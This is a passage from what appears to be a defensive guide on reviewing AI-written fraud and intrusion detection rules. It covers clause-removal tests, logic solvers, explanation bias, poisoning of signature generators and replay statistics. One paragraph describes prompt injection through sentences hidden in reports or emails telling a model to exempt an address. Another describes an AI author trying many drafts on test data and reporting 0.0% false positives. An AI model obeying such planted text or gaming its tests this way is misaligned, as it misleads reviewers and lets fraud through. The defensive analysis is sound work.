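| Fraudulent | 240 | 640 | 400 |
| Legitimate | 60 | 260 | 200 |
| Precision | 80% | 71% | 67% |
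| Recall | 24% | 64% | – |
| Net gain | $34,800 | $90,800 | $56,000 |

The last column matters most because 67% of the 600 payments that the exclusion lets through are fraudulent, while break-even precision is only about 12%. Declining them would save 400 × $150 = $60,000 in fraud and cost 200 × $20 = $4,000 in wrong declines. By the firm's own stated objective, the exclusion therefore costs it $56,000 a day. The exclusion would be worth keeping only if a wrong decline at a trusted merchant cost at least $300, fifteen times the figure in the acceptance statement.

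The exclusion raises the rule's precision from 71% to 80%. Removing any group of payments with precision below 71% would also raise it, because such a group pulls down the average. But if the group's precision was above 12%, removing it would lose the firm money. Scoring an AI author on precision therefore rewards such exclusions, even though they work against the objective.

However, the reviewer can't just delete the clause and approve the rule. It would then decline 260 legitimate payments a day, and more than 200 is a failure under the acceptance statement. The reviewer could send the 600 payments to an identity check, which would probably stop much of the fraud and let honest customers complete their purchases. There may also be a legitimate business reason for the list. For example, if trusted merchants had agreed to bear their own fraud losses, a missed fraud at one of them would cost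 the firm less than $150. But that reason should be in the acceptance statement, where other people can question it.

The same test works on conditions, which also narrow a rule. Deleting "the account is new" would make the rule also match large cross-border payments from older accounts. If only 2% of those were fraudulent, the condition would be worth keeping. For alternatives joined by "or", the reviewer deletes one and checks which matches the rule loses. The KQL query for "at" would lose a great many harmless matches without its broadest alternative.

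Deleting one clause at a time can miss a problem when two clauses overlap. Suppose the draft had one clause excluding trusted merchants and another excluding merchants that had been customers for five years, and both covered the same merchants. Deleting either exclusion alone would change nothing, so both would look harmless. The reviewer should also test the rule with all the exclusions deleted.

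### Fixed values and open patterns

A rule that contains a fixed date can change in meaning without anyone editing it. If the AI author defines a new account as one opened since 1 November 2026, the definition is sensible in December, but a year later it covers accounts more than twelve months old. The wording "opened in the last 30 days" avoids this.

Fixed names, such as the web addresses an attacker has used, go out of date when the attacker changes them, but they are still valuable. In the data that Teuwen and Zambon analysed, rules for specific domain names helped to detect 32 of the 42 incidents, although this partly reflects where the larger customer had placed its sensors. Four of the incidents were caught only by a rule less than eight days old, so new names need to be added quickly.

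Deleting old rules automatically would be a mistake, though. Ten incidents were caught only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One rule, last updated in 2014, targets Zeus, malware that generates new domain names by formula. The rule matches the structure of those names rather than a list of them, so it also detected a different infection that used a similar method. For a rule that depends on a list, the reviewer can ask who will update the list and when each entry expires.

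When a clause sets a threshold, the reviewer should find out where the number came from and what happens just below it. If "large" means over $500, a fraudster who learns this can spend $499. A threshold set just under the smallest fraud in the AI author's examples may also fit few cases beyond them. Replaying the rule at $400 and $600 would show whether the results depend heavily on the exact figure.

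Open patterns match more than their author intended. An exclusion for merchants whose names begin with "Northgate" would cover the department store it was written for, but also any fraudster who registered a shop called Northgate Gifts. An open pattern in a condition usually causes false positives, which people notice because customers complain, while one in an exclusion causes misses, which can go unnoticed for much longer.

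### What a logic solver can prove

Replay shows only what a clause does to stored events. A logic solver can answer some questions about every event that could occur. Amazon uses solvers to analyze access policies, which determine who can read or change data in its cloud. Access policies resemble detection rules because a computer applies a written condition to each request, and the condition may have exclusions.

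Amazon's tool for this is Zelkova. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explain it in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* with an example about a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers.

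Zelkova translates each policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. It then uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. The solver first looks for a request that satisfies "X and not Y". There is none, so Y allows everything X allows. But many requests satisfy "Y and not X". For example, Y lets both students and strangers read the class roster, because its folder pattern is open-ended and its exclusion mentions only students.

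The payment rule works the same way. Write L for a large payment, N for a new account, C for countries that differ and T for a trusted merchant. The draft is

D = L ∧ N ∧ C ∧ ¬T

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Without the exclusion, the rule is W = L ∧ N ∧ C. No payment can satisfy D ∧ ¬W, because D already requires everything in W. But W ∧ ¬D simplifies to L ∧ N ∧ C ∧ T, which describes a large payment from a new account, involving two countries, to a trusted merchant. Deleting the exclusion therefore only widens the rule, and the formula shows exactly which payments it adds.

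Running both checks on any change gives one of four results:

| Does the new rule match anything the old one doesn't? | Does the old rule match anything the new one doesn't? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | The change only widens the rule |
| No | Yes | The change only narrows the rule |
| Yes | Yes | The change does both |

A reviewer can compare the result with the AI author's description of the change. If the description is "reduces false positives" but the change also widens the rule, the widening needs an explanation. A change described as a tidy-up should leave the rule's behavior the same, and AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows how easily a tidy-up can alter it. Cedar is an access-policy language that Amazon designed for this kind of analysis. In the example, a photo-sharing app lets people view any photo they own, and any image file that isn't private.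 A developer splits this policy into three shorter ones, including one that blocks access to private files. The new version looks equivalent, but the tool reports that it allows less, because the privacy restriction now also applies to photos people own, so owners can't see their own private photos. If an AI author tidied a rule with several alternative conditions, an exclusion for trusted merchants could spread from one condition to the others in the same way.

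*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that two policies are guaranteed to be equivalent if the solver finds no request that only one of them allows. Tests can't guarantee this because they cover only a finite set of cases. When the policies differ, the tool described in *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) produces a specific request that one allows and the other denies, which is often easier to understand than the formula. The checks are also fast enough for a firm to run on every draft. They took 75 milliseconds on average in tests of Cedar, and Zelkova completes 99% of its queries within 160 milliseconds.

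Solvers can also find clauses that have no effect. AWS's tool reports conditions that contradict each other, permissions that another permission already covers, and permissions that a prohibition always overrides. In a detection rule, a contradictory condition would leave a gap that nobody would notice from the alerts.

Some requirements can themselves be written as policies. *AutoCedar* (2026), a system in which AI writes access policies, uses such requirements to check its output. The payment firm could rewrite its entry on burden as the condition that a rule may decline a payment only after offering the customer an identity check. The solver would then find a violation in the draft, which declines payments without offering one.

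*Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) describes measuring how much a change widens a policy by counting the possible requests that one version allows and the other doesn't. This count is a poor guide to the effect on a business because it gives every possible request the same weight. A change could add millions of possible payments that nobody ever makes, or a small category that includes half the firm's customers.

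The main limit of such proofs is that they compare a rule with another text, not with the world. A solver can prove that the draft flags fewer payments than the version without the exclusion, but not that the missing payments are fraudulent. It might also miss the misplaced pipe symbol in the rule for "at", because the rule's conditions don't contradict each other. To find that fault, someone would have to add to the formula how Linux records commands. A proof about the trusted list also holds whichever merchants are on it, so it can't show that someone has added a bad one.

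Some rules are also too complicated to translate. Zelkova returns "unknown" when a policy contains something it can't handle or when the solver runs out of time. Cedar reduces this problem by leaving out features that are hard to analyse, such as general loops. Detection languages like KQL can count events over time and combine several logs, so proving properties of their rules would probably be harder.

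### Does a readable rule make errors easier to find?

Reading a rule finds some faults but can miss others, which limits the common argument that written rules are good because people can check them. Of the 292 Sigma rules that Uetz and colleagues examined, 12 failed to detect what their authors intended, even though all 292 were readable and public, in a project with many contributors.

A person may understand exactly what a rule will do and still not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested these two abilities separately in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Some could see how the model calculated its prices, while others saw only the results. The model used either two features of an apartment or eight but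 made the same predictions either way, so only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this calculation corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people had the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the calculation made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price.

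The other two experiments suggest a remedy. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing its workings no longer made them worse at correcting its errors. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the workings again corrected the error less when there was no warning, but the warning left no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail had distracted people from the odd apartment.

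The participants were members of the public estimating prices, and a security engineer reading a rule may do better. The experiments undermine the assumption that making the logic visible is enough, but they don't show that readable rules are harder to check in general. The results support writing the acceptance statement before opening the draft, and they suggest showing the reviewer a few unusual events alongside the rule, such as a payment from someone who emigrated last week.

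AI authors also supply explanations, which may make matters worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

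The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw the neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase with explanations came when the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less, perhaps because people distrusted them. A reviewer who distrusts a very persuasive explanation may therefore still be swayed by a neutral one.

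*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found a similar problem among people with no experience of AI. When they saw a text explanation, they switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases where it was misleading them. The text barely helped them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience were misled most often by bar charts, at 59.0%.

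Comments inside code can have a similar influence. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) had 173 programmers solve a problem on their own and then gave them an AI's solution, with or without comments. Programmers used more of the AI's code when it had comments, whatever their level of expertise. All the AI's solutions were correct, so this may have been good judgement, and the experiment doesn't show that comments make reviewers more likely to accept bad code. But Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which comments made code seem more readable regardless of the comments' quality. This matters for detection rules because some AI authors, including Sublime Security's ADÉ, comment more heavily than human experts do.

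Comments are still useful if the reviewer reads them after the logic. The reviewer can hide the comments, read the rule and write a sentence describing which events it will match, then compare that sentence with the comments. For the payment rule, the reviewer might write "declines large cross-border payments from new accounts, unless the merchant is on our list", and then find the comment "blocks high-risk cross-border fraud". The comment leaves out the merchant exclusion, which lets through more fraud than the rule stops.

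## Checking the evidence the rule was written from

After reading the clauses, the reviewer checks where the AI author got them. The AI writes from evidence such as a threat report, a malicious email or a set of labelled payments, and some of that evidence may come from the people the rule targets. Researchers studied this problem closely between 2003 and 2008, when several systems automatically wrote intrusion signatures from captured worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer by exploiting a software flaw. These systems were much simpler than a language model, so it is easier to see how bad evidence led to a bad rule.

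### How Polygraph wrote a signature

At the time, experts typically needed hours or days to write a signature for a new worm. The first automatic generators looked for one long string of bytes that every copy of a worm shared, but a worm that scrambles most of its contents each time it spreads may not have one. In *Polygraph* (2005), Newsome, Karp and Song pointed out that such a worm can't scramble everything, because a request that exploits a particular flaw usually has to contain certain short strings, such as the keywords that lead the server into the faulty code. Each string may be common on its own, but few harmless requests contain them all.

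Polygraph started with traffic that another program had sorted into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool. It extracted the strings of two or more bytes that many suspicious samples shared, and combined them into three kinds of rule. A conjunction rule requires every string that all the samples share, in any order. A subsequence rule also requires them to appear in the same order. A Bayes rule gives a higher score to strings that are much more common in suspicious traffic than in innocuous traffic, and matches when the total score exceeds a threshold.

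The team tested these rules on a scrambled worm that attacked the Apache web server. They measured false positives on 125,301 recorded web requests and compared the results with those of rules that used a single string.

| Rule | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|
| Longest shared string ("HTTP/1.1" and a line break) | 92.5% |
| Best single string | 0.008% |
| Conjunction | 0.0024% |
| Subsequence | 0.0008% |
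| Bayes | 0.008% |

All five rules caught every copy of the worm, and the subsequence rule flagged only about one harmless request. Polygraph needed three samples to find the right rule. With two, it included strings the samples shared by coincidence, and the rule missed every later copy. Polygraph's rules still caught the worm when sorting errors made harmless traffic 80% of the suspicious pool.

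### Correct labels and misleading samples

In these tests, the strings the samples shared were either necessary for the attack or there by chance, but a worm's author can also add strings on purpose. The Polygraph team briefly warned of this. A year later, *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed how much damage the added strings could do even if every sample was correctly labelled.

Suppose every copy of a worm carries 400 strings it doesn't need. A conjunction rule will require all 400 as well as the necessary ones. The rule looks excellent because it matches every sample so far and almost no harmless traffic. But when the worm leaves out one of the 400, the rule misses every new copy. The generator can correct the rule once it captures a new sample, but the worm can then leave out another string.

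The team simulated this with a million vulnerable computers and a generator that monitored 1,000 addresses. The assumptions favoured the defenders, because the generator recognised every worm it received and distributed each new rule instantly. An ordinary scrambled worm infected 4,990 computers, about 0.5%, before the correct rule stopped it. A worm that dropped its unnecessary strings one at a time infected 330,000, or 33%.

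A worm that included the strings at random did almost as much damage, infecting 305,000 computers. If each copy includes each of the 400 strings with a probability of 99.5%, about 400 × 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 242 strings will appear in all of the first 100 samples, and the rule will require all 242. A new copy contains them all with a probability of 0.995²⁴², or about 30%, so the rule misses about 70% of new copies. A rival generator called Hamsa missed only 5% under the same conditions, because it stopped adding strings once a rule had few enough false positives. A condition that removes no false positives is therefore worth questioning even if every sample meets it, and the clause-removal test will find such conditions.

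Bayes rules resist this attack because they don't require every string. But an attacker can fill the samples with text common in one kind of legitimate traffic. Newsome and colleagues give the example of spam that contains phrases from job offers. A filter trained on it may be unable to block the spam without also blocking real job offers.

The innocuous pool is vulnerable too. Polygraph suggested using traffic about a month old, so that an attacker couldn't fill the pool with requests that resembled a new worm. But a patient attacker can plant misleading strings in that traffic before finding a flaw to exploit. Similarly, a fraudster could run an honest shop for six months, then use its clean record to get onto the payment firm's trusted list.

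### Decoys and blocked customers

*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes an attack that adds samples that don't belong in the suspicious pool. Each copy of the worm arrives with a harmless decoy, which shares some random strings with that copy but lacks the ones the exploit needs. Polygraph groups similar samples before it writes conjunction and subsequence rules, so it tends to pair each copy with its own decoy. The strings they share are useless for recognising any other copy.

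Polygraph wasn't publicly available, so the team built their own version from the published description. With one decoy per worm, half of the suspicious pool was noise, well below the 80% that Polygraph had tolerated. Even so, all three kinds of rule failed together in 44.4% of 45 runs, and with two decoys per worm they failed in 62.2%. In 20 runs with different decoy text, the failure rates were 20% with one decoy and 85% with two. The Bayes rules failed because the decoys also contained fragments of common legitimate requests. In one test, the strictest threshold that still caught the worm flagged 11.74% of harmless traffic, and any stricter threshold missed every copy.

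The difference between the two noise levels matters for any AI author whose developers report that it copes with messy data. Accidental errors are unlikely to all support the same wrong rule, but an attacker can choose errors that do.

An attacker may also want a rule that blocks legitimate users. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, tested this on Autograph, a generator that treats computers as suspicious if they make many failed connections. The researchers made their own machines do this, then send fragments of ordinary requests for a university web page. When the fragments were long enough for Autograph to use, it produced a rule blocking the page in at least 8 of every 10 rounds, even though the researchers had put the page's normal requests on its list of forbidden signatures. Many of the rules would have blocked every request from Internet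 Explorer, then a leading browser.

Replaying each new rule over stored traffic may not prevent this, because an attacker can target traffic that doesn't exist yet, such as a news page whose address will contain next month's date. The rule then has no false positives when someone tests it. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok describe two more attacks that replaying can't stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics. At the payment firm, the equivalent would be a rule that declines payments to a merchant that opens next week.

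Chung and Mok trace the weakness to generators that choose strings without checking what those strings do in the attack. They contrast these with Vigilante, which replays each attack in isolation and works out which features of the input made the attack succeed. They judge that Vigilante is probably not vulnerable, although they analysed its design and did not attack it.

### How many mistakes an attacker can force

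These attacks worked against particular programs, so a better program might have resisted them. But *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proved a limit on how much better any such program can be.

The correct rule for a phishing campaign might have three conditions, all of which an email must meet. If the attacker adds seven lookalikes to the emails for each condition, the program must choose each condition from eight features that seem equally likely to matter. There are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible rules, and only one is correct.

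The attacker can now choose an email that half of the remaining rules would flag and half would not. Whichever answer the program gives, half of the rules say that it is wrong, and the correct rule may be among them. In the worst case, the program makes a mistake each time and eliminates only half of the possibilities. It takes nine halvings to get from 512 rules to one, so the attacker can force at least nine mistakes. For n conditions with r equally plausible features each, the minimum is

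n × log₂ r

which here is 3 × 3 = 9. Choosing answers at random only halves the minimum, on average.

Most of the assumptions behind this result favour the defender. Every label is correct, the program receives the right answer after each mistake and can update its rule immediately, and the correct rule never changes. The attacker knows what kinds of features the program uses but may not know its exact settings. In practice, an organisation may never discover a miss, and thousands of emails can get through before anyone updates the rule. Nine mistakes in the proof could therefore mean much more harm in reality.

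The minimum number of errors is higher if the program must avoid one kind of error completely. To have no false positives, it has to start by requiring all 24 features. It can discard a lookalike only after missing an email that lacks it, so the attacker can force one miss for each of the 21 lookalikes. To have no misses, it has to flag every email that any of the 512 rules would flag, so the attacker can force 511 false positives. Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that attackers can manipulate such one-sided programs much more easily. This is another reason for an acceptance statement to say how bad each kind of error is and not demand zero of either.

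The minimum can be much lower if the correct conditions rarely occur together in ordinary traffic. With ten conditions and eight plausible features for each, the general minimum is 30. If no more than five of the ten conditions appear together in normal traffic, the minimum falls to 3 for a common family of algorithms that add up weighted features. These results don't guarantee that a program will perform this well, but they suggest where automatic rule-writing is most likely to work.

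A language model may escape part of this limit because it has learned things that aren't in the samples. For example, it may have learned that a phishing email needs some way to collect a password but doesn't need a particular greeting, so it can discard the greeting without first making a mistake. But if several features are equally plausible to an expert, the model has the same problem as the older programs. Large, cross-border payments from new accounts could be essential to a fraud, or just what one group of fraudsters happened to do last month.

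### What language models read

AI often writes detection rules from published threat intelligence, and the usual accuracy figures for this work don't measure whether the intelligence is true. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports 92% precision and 98% recall for a system that extracts attack details from text and images and turns them into candidate rules. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the 92% is for identifying the software calls a report mentions. A system could get a perfect score by correctly copying every detail of a false report.

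Automatic checks against the source have the same limitation. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* describes how AutoSigma uses a second language model to check that each rule has valid syntax and agrees with the report. This should catch details that the first model invented, but if the report is false, a rule that agrees with it will also be wrong.

*AuthRank* (2025) warns that attackers can easily add falsified reports, altered indicators (such as the web addresses an attack supposedly uses) and misleading vulnerability data to open threat feeds. An AI author that searches for more sources could find contradicting evidence, but it could also follow a chain of false documents, each citing the next. *AuthRank* proposes scoring how credible each source is. This should help against unknown publishers, but a reputable site can repeat a false claim in good faith, and one report repeated by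 five sites may look like five confirmations.

False information can also seem more reliable as it moves through an organisation. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform where a language model reads outside material, drafts a report and suggests ways to detect the attack. The platform publishes the draft to an internal knowledge base, where analysts review and finalise it. If another AI author later used that knowledge base, a stranger's claim could appear to be the company's own finding. Source records should therefore trace each claim back to whoever first made it.

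With email, the attacker has usually written the whole sample. Sublime Security's ADÉ wrote each rule in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* from only one email. Polygraph had failed with two samples. ADÉ can use general knowledge that Polygraph lacked, but one email still can't show which details the attacker will keep in the next one.

Outsiders can also influence past analyst verdicts, even though these look like internal evidence. An attacker might repeatedly set off an alert with harmless activity until analysts get used to dismissing it. An AI author that learned from those dismissals could reasonably propose an exclusion, which the attacker could then use.

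Unlike the worm programs, a language model may mistake a sentence in a report or email for an instruction, because it receives both its instructions and its source material as text. An attacker could use such a sentence to tell the model to exempt a certain address, and might hide it from human readers. Organisations can reduce the risk by separating the source from the instructions and limiting what the model can do while it reads. The reviewer can also search the raw text for anything addressed to an AI system, but this won't catch a document that contains false claims and no instructions.

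In the worm experiments, an opponent who supplied the evidence could influence the rule without access to the system that wrote it. The same is true when a language model writes the rule, but the experiments' infection and failure rates don't carry over, because language models choose features in a different way.

### Tracing each clause to its source

The reviewer can ask for a list that gives the source of every condition and exclusion. The list should come from a log of what the AI author opened, because its own explanation of where a clause came from may be wrong. The log shows only what the AI author had available, so the reviewer should also open each source and check that it supports the clause. For the payment rule, the list might look like this:

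| Clause | Source | Could an outsider have shaped it? | Independent evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment is large | 50 recent frauds | Yes, fraudsters chose the amounts | Frauds by other groups |
| The account is new | The same 50 frauds | Partly, since fraudsters chose when to open accounts but the firm recorded the dates | Frauds from other months |
| The countries differ | A report on a public website | Yes, anyone could have published it | Fraud that card issuers have confirmed |
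| Trusted merchants are exempt | Analysts' past verdicts | Yes, analysts cleared payments after the merchants vouched for them | Statements from the cardholders |

When an outsider has influenced a source, the clause based on it needs support from evidence the same person couldn't have influenced. The influence alone isn't a reason to discard the source, since nearly all evidence about attacks comes from attackers. The exclusion is the most worrying entry because the merchants who benefit from it also supplied the evidence for it. A dishonest merchant could have vouched for fraudulent orders, and the analysts would have recorded them as legitimate.

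The number of samples can be misleading. If 45 of the 50 frauds came from one group, they all reflect that group's habits and are closer to one independent sample than to 45. The reviewer should ask how many separate groups, campaigns or victims the samples represent. Newsome and colleagues also recommend using attack samples that the attacker didn't make. A security team can often produce these by carrying out the attack on an isolated machine. This also shows which features the attack needs. A payment firm can't stage realistic fraud as easily, so it may have to rely on confirmed cases from several banks.

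If a source remains doubtful, the reviewer can ask the AI author to write the rule again without it. The reviewer should also remove any documents that repeat the doubtful claim and use a fresh session, because the model may otherwise still use what it read before. This test helps to show why the AI author included a clause, whereas the clause-removal test shows what the clause does.

The reviewer needs several new drafts, because a language model can write different rules from the same evidence. Suppose the reviewer gets ten drafts written with the analysts' verdicts and ten written without them. If the trusted-merchant exclusion appears in nine of the first ten but only one of the others, it probably depends on the verdicts. The firm should then leave the exclusion out until cardholders' statements support it. If it appears nine times in both sets, the verdicts probably aren't the reason,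 and the AI author may be responding to something else, such as a score based on complaints or feedback on earlier drafts.

These checks take time, and people wanted automatic signatures in the 2000s because worms spread too fast for manual work. Chung and Mok wrote that administrators turn off a generator if they have to check every signature by hand. To keep the work manageable, a firm can have software compile the source lists and compare the drafts, and it can limit repeated drafting to exclusions and rules that block people automatically, when the evidence for them comes from outside. In an emergency, it could approve a rule for a day with a milder action, such as an identity check, while someone looks for independent evidence.

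## Testing the rule on past traffic

After tracing each clause to its source, the reviewer needs to replay the whole rule on past events that the AI author didn't use while drafting. AI authors such as Sublime Security's ADÉ have usually replayed the rule already, but good results on the events they used are weak evidence, because they fitted the rule to those events.

### A replay the AI author cannot tune to

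Testing many drafts on the same events can make a bad rule look perfect. Suppose a rule would flag 1% of harmless events in real use. The chance that it flags none of 281 harmless test events is 0.99²⁸¹, or about 6%. If an AI author tries 25 equally bad drafts on those events, each with different faults, the chance that at least one draft flags nothing is about 78%. The AI author could then submit that draft and report a false positive rate of 0.0%.

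To prevent this, the payment firm could let its AI author learn from payments up to the end of June and keep July's for the reviewer. A later month is a better test than a random sample of payments from the same months, because a group of fraudsters may use the same addresses for weeks. If the group's payments are split between the AI author's data and the test, a rule that only recognises those addresses will seem able to detect new fraud. When a draft fails, the reviewer should return a general reason rather than the list of payments it got wrong. After several failures the AI author may still have learned a lot about July, so the reviewer should switch to another month.

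Yamamoto and Katsurai (2026), in *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules*, kept some of their data separate in this way. Their system writes rules to detect attacks on internet-connected devices. A language model describes what makes a request malicious and can revise the description up to 13 times, using harmless traffic as counterexamples. The finished rules flagged none of 281 harmless requests that the researchers had kept out of this process. Two older programs that also learn from harmless traffic flagged 4.3% and 10.3%.

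The researchers measured the system's 81.5% detection rate on the same attacks it had used to write its rules. They acknowledge that the rate measures how often the system can produce a working rule, not whether that rule would catch a variant of the attack.

Even the clean result on harmless requests is weaker evidence than it seems. When Yamamoto and Katsurai removed the loop that revises failed drafts, the false positive rate stayed at 0.0%, so this test couldn't show whether the loop prevents false positives. Each rule applies only to a particular address and parameter on a particular kind of device, so probably few of the 281 harmless requests came close to matching. Legitimate requests to the same addresses would have been a harder test. Similarly, the payment firm learns little by replaying its draft over small domestic purchases, which can never match. It needs to test the draft on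 many large payments from new customers who have moved abroad or send goods there.

### Labels that arrive late or never

To count errors, the reviewer also has to know which stored events were harmful. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a real payment system gets this information. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, usually by calling the cardholder. They learn of other frauds when cardholders dispute the payments, and the system eventually treats every undisputed payment as genuine.

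| What happened to the payment | What the firm learns | Problem for a replay |
|---|---|---|
| An existing rule declined it | Usually nothing | Nobody knows whether it was fraud |
| An analyst investigated an alert | A verdict, often quickly | Covers mainly payments that already looked suspicious |
| The cardholder disputed it | A chargeback, after weeks or months | Some disputes are not about fraud |
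| Nobody questioned it | Nothing, so the firm assumes it was genuine | Includes fraud that nobody noticed |

Chargebacks are slow because cardholders first have to notice the payment and then complain to their bank, as *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts the usual delay at nearly a month. Some take much longer, since Visa allows 120 days for fraud disputes, according to ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* (2024). Investigators' own checks also take time. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) found that the operators of one real system had blocked only 1% of the affected cards within an hour of the first fraud on the card, and only 30% within a day. Most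 of the rest took up to a week or ten days.

If the reviewer replays a rule too soon, before the firm has confirmed much of the fraud, many of the rule's correct matches will look like mistakes. For example, if 240 of the draft rule's 300 daily matches are frauds but the firm has confirmed only 30% of those frauds, the reviewer will see 72 frauds and 228 apparent false positives. The rule's precision will seem to be 24% instead of 80%.

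Waiting solves only part of the problem, because the labels also depend on what the existing rules flag. Suppose two new rules each match 100 transactions, all of them fraudulent. Existing rules already send the first rule's matches to analysts, who confirm the fraud. The second rule's matches are a new kind of fraud that neither analysts nor cardholders have noticed, so the firm has recorded them as legitimate. In a replay, the first rule will seem perfect and the second useless, although only the second would catch fraud the firm currently misses.

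The remedy is to have analysts check a random sample of payments, whether or not any rule flagged them. For payments that existing rules decline, the firm would have to let a few through to see what happens. A later section covers these control samples. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) uses such random audits to decide when a firm has enough evidence to approve or block payments automatically. In simulations on three public datasets, Deng found that auditing very few payments delayed automation, while auditing too many used up the analyst time that automation was supposed to save.

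July's payments would suit a December review, because nearly all disputes about them will have arrived by the end of November. But the labels will be about 140 days old on average, and fraud may have changed since. Deng proves that past labels alone can't guarantee anything about current decisions. Without a limit on how fast things change, the same records are consistent with all current decisions being right and with all of them being wrong.

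Deng's solution is to assume a maximum rate of change and add an allowance for the age of the labels. Suppose July's payments show that at most 25% of the rule's declines are mistakes. If the firm assumes this share can rise by no more than 0.1 percentage points a day, the allowance for labels that are 140 days old is 140 × 0.1 = 14 points, and the reviewer should plan for up to 39%. Precision would then be at least 61%, still far above the break-even 12%. The result is only as reliable as the assumed rate, which the firm has to choose from experience.

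As a rough check, the reviewer can replay the rule a second time, over last week's payments. Those payments are too recent to have reliable labels, but the reviewer can still count how many the rule matches. If it matched 300 payments a day in July and 2,000 a day last week, the old error rates are probably out of date.

### What a clean replay proves

A rule with no false positives in a replay may still have many in use. If its true false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing none among n harmless events is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

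(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

For small f, the left-hand side is close to e^(−fn), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the upper limit on f at 95% confidence is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the formula to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

| Harmless events tested, none flagged | Upper limit on the false positive rate | False positives a day among a million harmless events |
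|---|---|---|
| 281 | 1 in 94 | 10,700 |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 200 |
| 45,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 67 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000 | 3 |

Yamamoto and Katsurai's 0.0% is therefore consistent with a rate of about 1%. Even a rule that flags none of 45,000 harmless events, roughly the size of the email collection in ADÉ's test, could still produce about 67 false positives a day among a million events. The payment firm's draft rule, for example, wrongly declines one harmless payment in 16,650, yet it has about a 7% chance of flagging none of 45,000. The firm's acceptance statement allows up to 200 wrong declines a day, so a replay of about 15,000 harmless payments with no false positives would be just enough to support that limit.

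Rejecting a bad rule takes much less data. In *Trident* (2026), a paper on detecting malware, researchers asked Google's Gemini to write a rule based on behaviour it had labelled suspicious in one program. The rule flagged 158 of 7,006 harmless programs, or 2.3%. The behaviour was apparently much more common in legitimate software than Gemini's assessment had implied.

The 3/n formula assumes that the test events are a random sample of the events the rule will run on. Payments from one quiet Tuesday aren't such a sample, even if there are a million of them. Even the billions of web records that Garg and colleagues use for RuleForge can reveal false positives only in the kinds of traffic those records contain.

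### The base-rate argument

The rarer the harmful events are, the lower the false positive rate has to be. The best-known version of this argument is in Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of those events are intrusions.

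A detector that catches both intrusions and flags one harmless event in 100,000 will raise about three alarms a day, two of them real, so its precision is about 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls to about 58%. But if it flags one harmless event in 1,000, there will be about 100 false alarms a day, and precision will be only 2% even though the detector misses nothing. In general,

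precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d is recall and f is the false positive rate. When b is tiny, f matters far more than d.

Precision measured on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless events is almost meaningless. GRIDAI, one of the systems that Yamamoto and Katsurai compared with their own, detected 69.5% of 281 attacks and flagged about 0.5% of 281 harmless requests, which gives a precision of 99%. At the same rates on Axelsson's network, it would raise about 500 false alarms and one or two real ones a day, so precision would be below 0.3%. The reviewer should recalculate precision using the two error rates from the test and the base rate of attacks in the organisation's own traffic.

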